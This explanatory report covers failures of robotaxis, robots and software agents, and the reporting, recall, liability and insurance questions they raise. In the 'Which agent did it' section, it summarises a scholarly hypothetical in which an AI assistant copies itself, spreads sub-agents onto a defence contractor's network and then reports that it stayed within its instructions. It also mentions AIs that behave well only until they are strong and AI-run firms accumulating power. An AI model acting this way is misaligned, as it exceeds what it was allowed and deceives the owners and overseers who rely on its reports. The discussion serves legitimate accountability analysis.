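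A stationary electric car uses little power, but a driverless one has to keep its computers and sensors running. If these and the air conditioning draw 4 kilowatts, a car with 20 kilowatt-hours left lasts five hours in a jam, and one with 6 lasts an hour and a half. So the cars whose batteries ran out had probably entered the area with little charge.

It is unclear how many cars ran out, why Waymo sent them there with so little charge, and what it has changed since. A flat battery is an especially bad failure because the car loses the power to reach the kerb. A simple precaution would be to reserve enough charge for each car to leave the area and park, assuming that traffic comes to a total standstill. The date and place of the fireworks were public, so Waymo could also have kept cars with low batteries away.

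### How many people it takes to help a fleet

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers a car's questions or suggests what it should do. If a fleet has 4,000 cars, about as many as Waymo had in autumn 2026, and each car needs one two-minute call an hour, the calls take 8,000 minutes an hour, enough to keep about 133 operators busy. With 150 on duty, about 17 would be free on average.

If all 4,000 cars call at once, the 150 operators have 8,000 minutes of work, which takes them about 53 minutes if no car needs help again. If cars go back to calling once an hour after an operator has answered them, the queue takes about two hours and ten minutes to clear.

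A power cut is worse, because a car that has crossed one junction without working lights soon comes to another. Suppose every moving car needs help once every ten minutes. The 150 operators can answer 75 calls a minute, which is enough to keep 750 cars moving. The other 3,250 are waiting at any one time, each for about 43 minutes, and the queue stays that long until the power returns or the fleet operator takes cars off the road.

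Adding operators in proportion to the fleet doesn't shorten the wait. A fleet of 40,000 cars with 1,500 operators also needs 53 minutes to handle every car if they all call at once. Better driving software could even make the wait longer. If each of 4,000 cars calls only once in ten hours, about 13 operators can handle the normal load, and a company might keep only 15 on duty to save money. If all 4,000 cars then call at once, the last one waits almost nine hours.

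For a million machines, answering everyone within ten minutes would take 200,000 operators on duty. No company will pay for that, so large fleets need other ways to cope:

- The machine reaches an acceptable minimal-risk condition without help, so a long wait is an inconvenience and not a danger.
- One decision covers many machines, as when Waymo now informs its whole fleet about a power cut.
- Operators deal first with the car that blocks an ambulance or traps a passenger.
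- The company limits how many cars it has in one district, and reduces the number before a storm or a fireworks display.

Remote help also fails when the connection fails. If Zhu is right about Wuhan, the cars lost the same connection that Baidu needed to help them. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, has called for rules on the use of remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A useful first rule might require each company to publish how many cars it has per remote operator and how long the queue would be if all the cars called for help at once.

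Sometimes a person has to go to the machine. If it takes an hour to reach and move each car, 20 drivers need more than three hours to move 63 cars and 75 hours to move 1,500. In San Francisco, emergency crews moved at least two of the cars. The city and Waymo agree that crews are doing too much of this work, which takes them away from fires and patients.

### Robots that balance, carry or hold someone

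A robot that is balancing, carrying a load or holding a person may have no safe way to stop immediately, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a "minimum-risk transition" that depends on the task.

In August 2026 a humanoid robot fell onto its back during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, after its remote-control link reportedly failed. It then thrashed its arms and legs while engineers struggled to hold it down and switch it off, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026). The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Lâm Đồng's *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục* (2026) reports that the lost link upset the robot's balance, and that robots normally lock their joints or cut their power when they lose the control signal. These accounts seem to rest mainly on a video, so the cause is uncertain. A person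 was apparently steering the robot, so it may not have been an embodied agent, but staff would face the same problem if a robot running a learned policy lost its balance.

The right response changed within seconds. While the robot was upright, cutting the power would have made it fall, and locking its joints would probably have toppled it too. If a stiff robot 1.7 metres tall topples, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). Once the robot was on its back, cutting the power would have ended the danger.

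Designers have at least three ways to make this less dangerous. One is a controlled collapse, in which the robot kneels or folds up before its power goes off. If a 70-kilogram robot crouches to lower its centre of mass from 90 cm to 45 cm above the floor, the energy of the remaining fall drops by half, from about 620 joules to 310. The robot can also fold away from a person standing next to it. But it needs power, working joints and a sense of balance for another second or two, so the designer has to make those parts fail-operational. A small backup battery covers a power failure but not a faulty balance controller.

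A wide, heavy wheeled base avoids most of the problem because it stays upright without power. It can't climb stairs, takes up more room in a corridor, and can still tip over if the robot holds something heavy high up. Most care homes have flat floors and a lift, so a drinks robot there gains little from legs.

The third option is a physical off switch. A column in Mint (2026) calls for one that cuts the power to a robot's motors without depending on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's own software. It would have helped in Beijing. But cutting the power at once would make a standing robot fall. Factory engineers already distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. On a humanoid, pressing the button could start a crouch, and a separate timer could cut the power two seconds later, whatever the software was doing, so a thrashing robot would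 continue for at most two seconds.

Failures are hardest to handle when a robot is holding a person. Suppose the main computer crashes while a care home's robot is moving a resident from bed to wheelchair. The resident falls if the robot's arms go limp, and is left hanging, perhaps with an arm around the ribs, if they lock. The least bad outcome is to lower the resident slowly onto the nearest surface, which might take ten seconds and needs working power and sensors. Patient hoists have a simpler backup, a manual release that lets a nurse lower the person when the motor fails. A robot could have a similar release, along with brakes that lock when the power fails. But a nurse has to be within reach to use the release, so the home shouldn't let the robot lift anyone while it is alone with them.

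### What software agents can borrow from online services

A software agent has no physical weight, so it can usually stop safely if it stops between steps. But if an agent halts after paying 120 of 200 employees and a new copy starts from the beginning, those 120 people get paid twice. Large online services have dealt with such failures for decades, and most of their methods also suit agents.

Payment systems solve the wages problem by giving each payment a unique number. If the bank receives the same number again, it returns the first result and moves no money, so an agent that doesn't know whether a payment went through can safely send it again with the same number. Other actions can be undone. A booking agent can reserve a hotel with free cancellation before it buys a non-refundable train ticket, so that if the train purchase fails, it can cancel the hotel for free.

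In a staged release, a company updates a small share of its agents before the rest. Suppose it has a million agents, each doing 100 tasks a day, and the new version causes one task in 100,000 to fail. If the company updates 10,000 agents first, about ten tasks fail on the first day. Updating all million at once would have caused about 1,000 failures. The method works only if somebody notices those ten, and it misses faults that appear only on a later date. It can also miss failures that spread between agents, because a small group may have too few contacts for a failure to spread.

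Rollback means going back to the last version that worked. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update without a staged release, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Withdrawing the update after 78 minutes limited the damage, but people still spent days repairing many of the machines by hand. An agent's old version is usually easier to restore, unless the supplier has retired the old model. But rollback doesn't reverse anything the bad version did, such as sending emails or leaving misleading notes in a shared record. Operators should also restore or clear the data that agents read.

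A circuit breaker cuts off a failing service before it does more damage. If a hotel site returns errors on, for example, 20 requests in a row, the breaker blocks further requests for a minute, then lets one through as a test. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes. Learned agents often fail without an error message. An agent that refunds the wrong customers still completes every refund, so the breaker has to monitor outcomes. If an agent normally makes 40 refunds an hour, the breaker could trip at 200 and send the rest to a person. The breaker has to be outside the model, in the payment service for instance, so that the agent can't work around it. A busy day after a product recall could trip it by mistake, but that would only delay some refunds.

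A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time. An agent limited to 50 emails an hour can send at most 1,200 bad ones before an owner who checks once a day finds out. Limits also protect the services that agents use. When a travel site comes back after a failure, a million agents retrying in the same second could make it fail again. Engineers avoid this by making each client wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failed attempt.

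Isolation means splitting a population into groups that share as little as possible. If a company divides its agents into 20 equal groups, each with its own servers, credentials and shared records, a server fault or a falsified record in one group affects 5% of the agents. The groups also need to update at different times, because a bad version installed everywhere at once would affect all of them.

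Companies also rehearse failures. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours, so that engineers would be available when it exposed a weakness. An operator of booking agents could cut off the payment service for ten minutes, or switch to a backup model, and check whether any traveller ends up with two hotel bookings. A weaker backup model should get narrower permissions, since the evidence that the main model is reliable doesn't apply to it.

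Robots run on software, so many of these methods carry over, but some only in part.

| Method | What it does for robots and driverless cars |
|---|---|
| Staged release | Works. The operator updates a few parked machines in each city first. |
| Rollback | Restores the software, but cars that stopped in a fast lane are still there. |
| Circuit breaker | Can block new trips. Machines already under way need somewhere safe to go. |
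| Rate limit | Becomes a cap on speed, force or the number of cars in one district. |
| Isolation | Works for servers and software versions, but cars from separate groups share the same road and can block one another. |
| Safe repetition | "Drive to the kitchen" is safe to repeat. "Pour 200 ml" isn't, unless the robot first checks the glass. |
| Undoing an action | No counterpart for an injury or a broken object. |
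| Instant replacement | No counterpart. A spare robot has to travel, and the broken one is still in the way. |
| Rehearsed failures | Works on a closed site or with a few machines at a time. |

Robot fleets can't let parts fail and replace them quickly, as online services often do. A web company can lose a hundred servers without customers noticing because other servers take over within seconds, but a hundred robot taxis stopped on a ring road hold up the traffic behind them until someone has moved each one. Fleet operators therefore have to put more effort into how each machine behaves in the first minute after a failure.

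Rehearsal would probably have exposed the weaknesses in Wuhan and San Francisco. An operator could take 50 cars to a closed track, cut their connection while they are moving, and count how many reach the side of the road. It could also have a few hundred simulated cars call the real remote staff at once and time the queue. The city's part is harder to rehearse because fire crews, police and several companies have to work together. San Francisco's supervisors have asked Waymo and city agencies to help the transportation authority use a federal grant to develop joint procedures for major emergencies.

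## Who answers for harm, and how failures are reported and corrected

By September 2026, Baidu still had not published why its robotaxis had stopped in Wuhan, so the public could not check whether the company had fixed the right problem.

Accountability after a failure means that people can find out what happened, that someone corrects the fault, and that someone has to explain the failure to somebody who can impose consequences, such as a court or a regulator.

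Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is narrower than accountability. Suppose a care robot scalds a resident in the bath, and the maker pays the family on condition that nobody discusses the case, then leaves the software as it is. The maker has met its liability with hardly any accountability. A company can also be held accountable when it owes no compensation. Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026 hurt nobody, so the company owed nothing, but it had to explain itself to two regulators and take its cars off the freeways.

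Blame, the judgement that a person did wrong, doesn't by itself repair a faulty system. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators concluded that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, although the investigators also found that its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who, like this driver, takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

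A driverless car removes even that person. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn. They had no driver to fine, so they told the company about the "glitch", and nobody was held responsible (Los Angeles Times, *Can driverless cars get tickets?*, 2025). California has since adopted rules that let police cite the company that owns the car, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials can have them clear their cars out of an area within two minutes. The Teamsters union had compared the underlying law to a courtesy note, because lawmakers dropped an earlier version with ordinary traffic tickets. But the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict or suspend a permit, which a large company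 has more reason to fear than a fine.

### Records of what happened

Finding out what happened depends on records that nobody can change unnoticed. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash, or fingerprint, of the previous one. Suppose entry 57 of a booking agent's log is "paid hotel 280 euros". Entry 58 contains its own text plus the hash of entry 57. If someone later changes 280 to 180, the hash of entry 57 no longer matches the copy in entry 58. Updating that copy changes the hash of entry 58, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 59, so a forger has to rewrite every later entry as well.

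Somebody who controls an agent's whole log can rewrite it and recompute its hashes in a second. The operator should therefore send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its insurer, every hour, so that a forger could rewrite only the last hour unnoticed. A hash usually takes up 32 bytes, so this comes to about 280 kilobytes a year per agent. An operator with a million agents can combine their hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one is left, and send only that one. Anybody checking a single agent's log then needs only 20 other hashes to confirm that its hash was included.

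The chain proves that nobody altered an entry after it was written, but not that the entry was true or that the agent recorded everything it did. So the payment service should record the payment, and the agent shouldn't be able to write to that record.

Robots need something closer to an aircraft's flight recorder, which stores at least 25 hours of measurements in a case built to survive a crash. Airliners also record cockpit sound. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the aircraft landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time. It kept only the last two hours of sound, so it recorded over the emergency. A robot's recorder should save its data automatically after anything unusual.

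In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry a device that continuously stores what they sense, their internal state and the commands they give. If a drinks robot has four cameras that each produce 5 megabits a second, it records 9 gigabytes of video an hour, and a thousand robots working 16 hours a day record 144 terabytes daily. At that volume, an operator would probably keep only the last few hours and save them permanently only after a trigger such as a fall or a hard stop.

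But when the robot brings plain water to the resident with a swallowing disorder, nothing triggers the recorder. The resident may develop pneumonia several days later, and by then the recorder has overwritten its data from the delivery. So the robot also needs to keep a small permanent record of who requested each errand, what it delivered, to whom, and which software version it was running. At 500 bytes an errand, 200 errands a day take up 100 kilobytes. Short entries also intrude less on residents than months of bedroom video would.

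Even a complete log doesn't show why a learned policy acted as it did, because it records a camera image and a movement but no rule that an engineer could identify as the cause. The model can produce a plausible explanation when asked, but that explanation is also generated output and may have little to do with the cause. Engineers learn more by running the same version of the model on the saved image, changing one thing, such as the colour of the cup, and checking whether the robot still squeezes too hard. A company that rents its model may be unable to do this because the supplier has retired that version.

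### Reporting failures

The best-known requirement to report failures of machine-learning systems covers crashes on American roads. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has ordered named companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds afterwards. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also covers driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises. A company has five days to report a driverless-car crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag goes off or a vehicle needs a tow. It reports less serious crashes monthly.

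NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) loosened these rules from 16 June 2025. Companies previously had one day to report deaths, hospital cases and crashes with pedestrians, and had to report every driverless-car crash, however small. They now have to report a minor driverless-car crash only if it probably caused more than $1,000 of damage, or if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed a tow.

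According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency often took several days to follow up on a report, so the one-day deadline kept companies' staff on call at weekends for little benefit. NHTSA estimates that annual paperwork has fallen from 31,319 hours to 19,208. In 2026 it asked for comments on extending the order, received 14, and left the text unchanged.

The longer deadline probably does little harm, since a car's data don't degrade in four days. The damage threshold is more worrying. If a driverless car brakes for no reason and the driver behind bumps it gently, the company may not have to report anything, although many such bumps would be the clearest sign of a braking fault. NHTSA also lets companies request confidentiality for three fields that an engineer at another company would want to see: the software version, the description of the crash,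 and whether the car was inside its operating domain. The order still doesn't require companies to report mileage or fleet size.

The biggest gap is that the order covers only crashes. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything, or blocks an ambulance, triggers no report. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a Waymo that blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes after a fatal gas explosion in 2026, while a remote dispatcher lost time by asking an officer for identification. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA wrote to developers in July about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Less than two weeks earlier, NHTSA had withdrawn its plan for a voluntary safety and transparency programme,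 according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The aviation industry learned to collect reports of near misses after a disaster. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a mountain on the way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly cleared the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

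Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and shares what it learns. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year, but they can't be used to measure how common a mistake is, because reporting is voluntary.

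A robot has no reputation to protect, and its operator could report its near misses automatically, but doing so could expose the operator to lawsuits or help its competitors. A neutral body could collect reports of closed-lane incidents from every robotaxi company, remove the names and share the details, so that other companies could learn from one company's trouble with traffic cones. Removing the names may not hide the company's identity, though, if it runs most of the driverless taxis on a state's freeways.

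Software agents and household robots have only fragments of such a system:

| Scheme | What it collects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models | Critical safety incidents, which large developers must report to the state within 15 days | Everyday failures, such as thousands of wrong refunds |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving systems that the law classes as high-risk | Most shopping and booking agents |
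| Public incident databases, such as the OECD's | Mostly what journalists have noticed | Quiet failures, and anything a company settles privately |
| US consumer product law | Defects that could create a substantial hazard, which makers must report within 24 hours of learning of them | Near misses that don't point to a defect |
| EU product safety rules | Accidents in which a consumer product injures somebody | Near misses, and probably many machines sold only to businesses |

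If a faulty update made a booking agent overcharge 5,000 travellers by 40 euros, the operator would probably not have to report it under any of these rules.

### Correcting a whole fleet

A recall is a maker's formal notice that a product has a safety defect, and a plan to repair it. American law requires one even if the maker has already repaired every unit, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains about Waymo cars that had hit chains and gates. A recall of a driverless fleet is therefore often the public record of a repair already made.

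Waymo's trouble with freeway construction shows that a software repair can be quick but may leave much unresolved. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, describes 13 incidents. Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, and seven drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The software had either not recognised the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, began updating its 3,871 affected cars on 16 June, and had finished by 29 June.

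In an ordinary recall, owners have to take their cars to a workshop, and in the United States a quarter or more of them typically don't. Waymo owns its cars, so it reached all of them in two weeks without having to contact individual owners.

Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on just two days, when several cars running the same software encountered the same roadworks. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) also reports two incidents in Phoenix on one day in December 2023, both in the same rare situation. An automatic warning from the first car to the rest might prevent most of these repeat incidents, without waiting for engineers to understand the fault.

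The construction problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes two episodes that alarmed state officials. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

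On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". The company may not even test on freeways until it shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere.

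Waymo filed the recall, number 26E086000, on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the entire fleet. Waymo has no permanent remedy yet, and for now the repair is to keep the cars off freeways.

The spring filing lists 13 incidents in 38 days and the autumn one 11 in 40. That is a small drop, but incidents per mile could have fallen considerably after the update, because the fleet had grown by 16% and Waymo had widened its Californian freeway service in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Nobody outside the company can calculate the rate, because NHTSA doesn't collect mileage and Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

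The two regulators also differ in who decides whether a fix is good enough. In June, Waymo made that decision about its update itself and returned to the freeways. NHTSA doesn't approve a recall repair in advance, though it can investigate later. In November the decision passed to the DMV, which issues Waymo's permit and can withhold it until its staff are satisfied with the evidence. The DMV's approach seems better for software that a company can only test by sampling, provided the agency has people who can judge the evidence.

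Recall 26E087000, filed the same day, also covers 4,488 cars and concerns police who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the crash that led to it. On 8 May, a Waymo stopped at a junction when a police officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A federal crash report from Austin, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same collision, at 8 miles an hour with no injuries.

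Waymo began sending out the new software in mid-September and finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the crash. The notice became public only at the end of November, partly because the company and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should respond to hand signals, the kind of question that can take months to settle.

The fault resembles an older one. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated its fleet, but The Straits Times reports that most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after the update. In both cases the car stopped correctly but did not keep obeying the order to stop. A recall that describes a particular situation, such as meeting a school bus or a police officer, may miss a weakness that the situations share.

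Waymo has had to revisit how its cars handle both construction zones and school buses after installing a fix in every car. Replacing a faulty bolt completes the recall for that car, but an updated learned policy still has to be tested after it is installed. An update can also increase other risks. The June version gave construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards, so engineers had to check that the cars hadn't become worse at avoiding those hazards. A regulator could keep a software recall open until the fleet has driven an agreed distance without the fault.

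### Who pays

Suppose the resident who asked for a "nice and toasty" bath is badly scalded. Four parties might have to pay.

| Party | What it controls | When it might be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the robot | Design, safety limits, updates | It sold a bath robot without a temperature limit |
| Supplier of the model | How the model interprets requests | Its model was defective when the maker built it in |
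| Operator, here the care home | Where the robot works and who supervises it | Staff removed the valve or ignored an update |
| User, here a nurse | The request | The nurse overrode a clear warning |

Each can blame the other three, and the family has the least information. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to help families like this one. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. The family must show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anybody was careless. Software counts as a product, and a supplier whose defective component caused the harm is liable alongside the maker, so the family can claim the full amount from either.

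If the company refuses to disclose evidence a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes the product was defective. It can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows a defect is likely. Makers therefore have good reason to keep the records described above. They also remain liable for defects caused by their later updates.

Makers of learned robots will probably rely on the defence that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence removes liability unless national law excludes it. A maker could argue that nobody can test every input to a learned policy. The family could answer that the maker knew this and should have fitted a valve. Courts haven't settled the question, but the family seems to have the stronger argument where the hazard has a simple engineering solution.

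The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover money that an AI booking agent wastes on the wrong train ticket, which remains a matter of contract. Businesses can't claim under it. The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on faults involving AI in 2025, so a claim against a careless operator still depends on each country's own law.

In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee dropped a phone and reached for it, and the car ran through a junction into a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla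 said it would appeal.

The case also depended on data that the car saved at the moment of the crash. Tesla had said it couldn't find the data, but a hacker hired by the victims' lawyers recovered them from the car's computer. Families can't count on finding such an expert, so a company shouldn't have sole control of a recorder whose data might incriminate it.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle who is responsible for harm before it happens. Each self-driving car must have an authorised entity, usually the maker or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is in control, and a taxi service with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. Inspectors will investigate accidents to prevent repeats,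 without assigning blame, as aviation investigators do. A 2018 law makes the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever is at fault. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in late 2027. The scheme relies on each car having a registration number and one body that applied for its approval, which most software agents lack.

### Which agent did it

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives an example of how hard it can be to identify the agent that caused harm. A man lets an AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, each remaining system reports that it stayed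 within its instructions, and the log lists a version of the assistant that nobody admits to running.

A lawyer could count the 18 copies of the assistant as one agent, because they started out identical, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties each action to a person who can be held responsible, and the signed chain of permissions behind Ana's kettle is one way to provide it. Thick identity separates the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one.

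They argue that thick identity matters because holding humans liable deters only harm that a human could have prevented. If an employee commits a murder that no employer could have foreseen, punishing only the employer does little to deter other employees from murder. An agent pursuing its task as it understands it may likewise do harm that a careful owner couldn't have predicted. A penalty that sets back the agent's own goals could deter it, whether or not it has feelings.

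An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a proposed registered legal entity that identifiable people own and AI agents run. It can hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Every official action requires the A-corp's digital certificate, which the owner first gives to a managing agent. That agent can then grant narrower permissions to other agents. Because the certificate can be traced to the owner, each official action is linked to an identifiable person. This link is called thin identity.

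Thick identity would emerge from A-corps' ownership of property. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a managing agent would share control only with agents whose goals match its own. A-corps whose managers chose badly would lose their resources and disappear. The survivors would behave as coherent units and avoid breaking the law, because paying damages would use up resources they need.

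However, an A-corp with little property has little to lose. One that owns 5,000 euros and can make 20,000 from a fraud still comes out ahead after losing everything it owns, as long as it moves the proceeds first. The scheme would need minimum capital or compulsory insurance, and owners would sometimes have to be personally liable. The incentive also fails for an agent that exists for one task and doesn't need next month's computing power. And the selection process rewards A-corps that avoid getting caught as well as those that obey the law.

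The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would mainly be useful for crime and would register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could make registration a condition of entering their markets or buying computing power. They also discuss the objections that an AI might behave well only until it is strong enough not to, and that AI-run companies could gradually gather wealth and power at people's expense. This last danger is greater in a system that relies on agents owning property.

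Thin identity is enough for a fleet of drinks robots, since one company controls every copy and can change them all. Thick identity would matter for agents that run for months, earn their own money and have owners who rarely check on them. Until there are many such agents, requiring a reachable and solvent person or company behind every agent would solve more of the problem, with less risk, than thick identity would.

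### Insurance

The money to pay for harm usually comes from insurance, and insurers have been limiting their cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI. A care home whose policy contains such a clause may discover after the scalding that it is not covered.

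Others are building specialised cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, combines insurance with a standard for agents called AIUC-1, under which auditors test an agent for problems such as data leaks and harmful actions. The idea dates back to at least the 1890s, when UL, which now publishes the safety-case standard for driverless vehicles, began testing electrical equipment for fire insurers. An underwriter who charges more for an agent without spending limits may influence its owner sooner than a regulator does. But fire insurers had many years of separate fires to learn from, while records of last year's agents are of little use for predicting how this year's models will behave.

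Shared failures are harder to insure than independent ones. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance a year of causing a loss of 100,000 euros. The insurer expects 100 claims, or 10 million euros, and each customer's share is 1,000 euros. If the failures are independent, the total will almost never exceed 130 claims, so the insurer needs about 3 million euros in reserve on top of premiums. If investors want 8% a year for providing that money, each premium rises by 24 euros.

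Now suppose one shared fault causes all the failures. Claims still average 10 million euros a year, but they arrive as a single bill for a billion in one year out of 100. The insurer has to find 990 million beyond that year's premiums. At 8%, keeping that money available costs about 79 million a year, which raises the premium from 1,024 euros to around 8,900. Few customers would pay that, and an insurer that charged less could go bankrupt in the one bad year, when all 10,000 customers needed it.

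Insurers can cap what they pay for any single event, which leaves victims to bear the losses above the cap. They can also charge operators less for splitting their populations into separate groups. If the 10,000 agents ran in 20 groups that failed independently, three groups failing in the same year would cost 150 million euros, and four or more would fail in the same year only about once in 24,000 years. The premium would fall to roughly 2,100 euros. An underwriter would have to check what the groups still have in common, starting with the model, before granting that discount.
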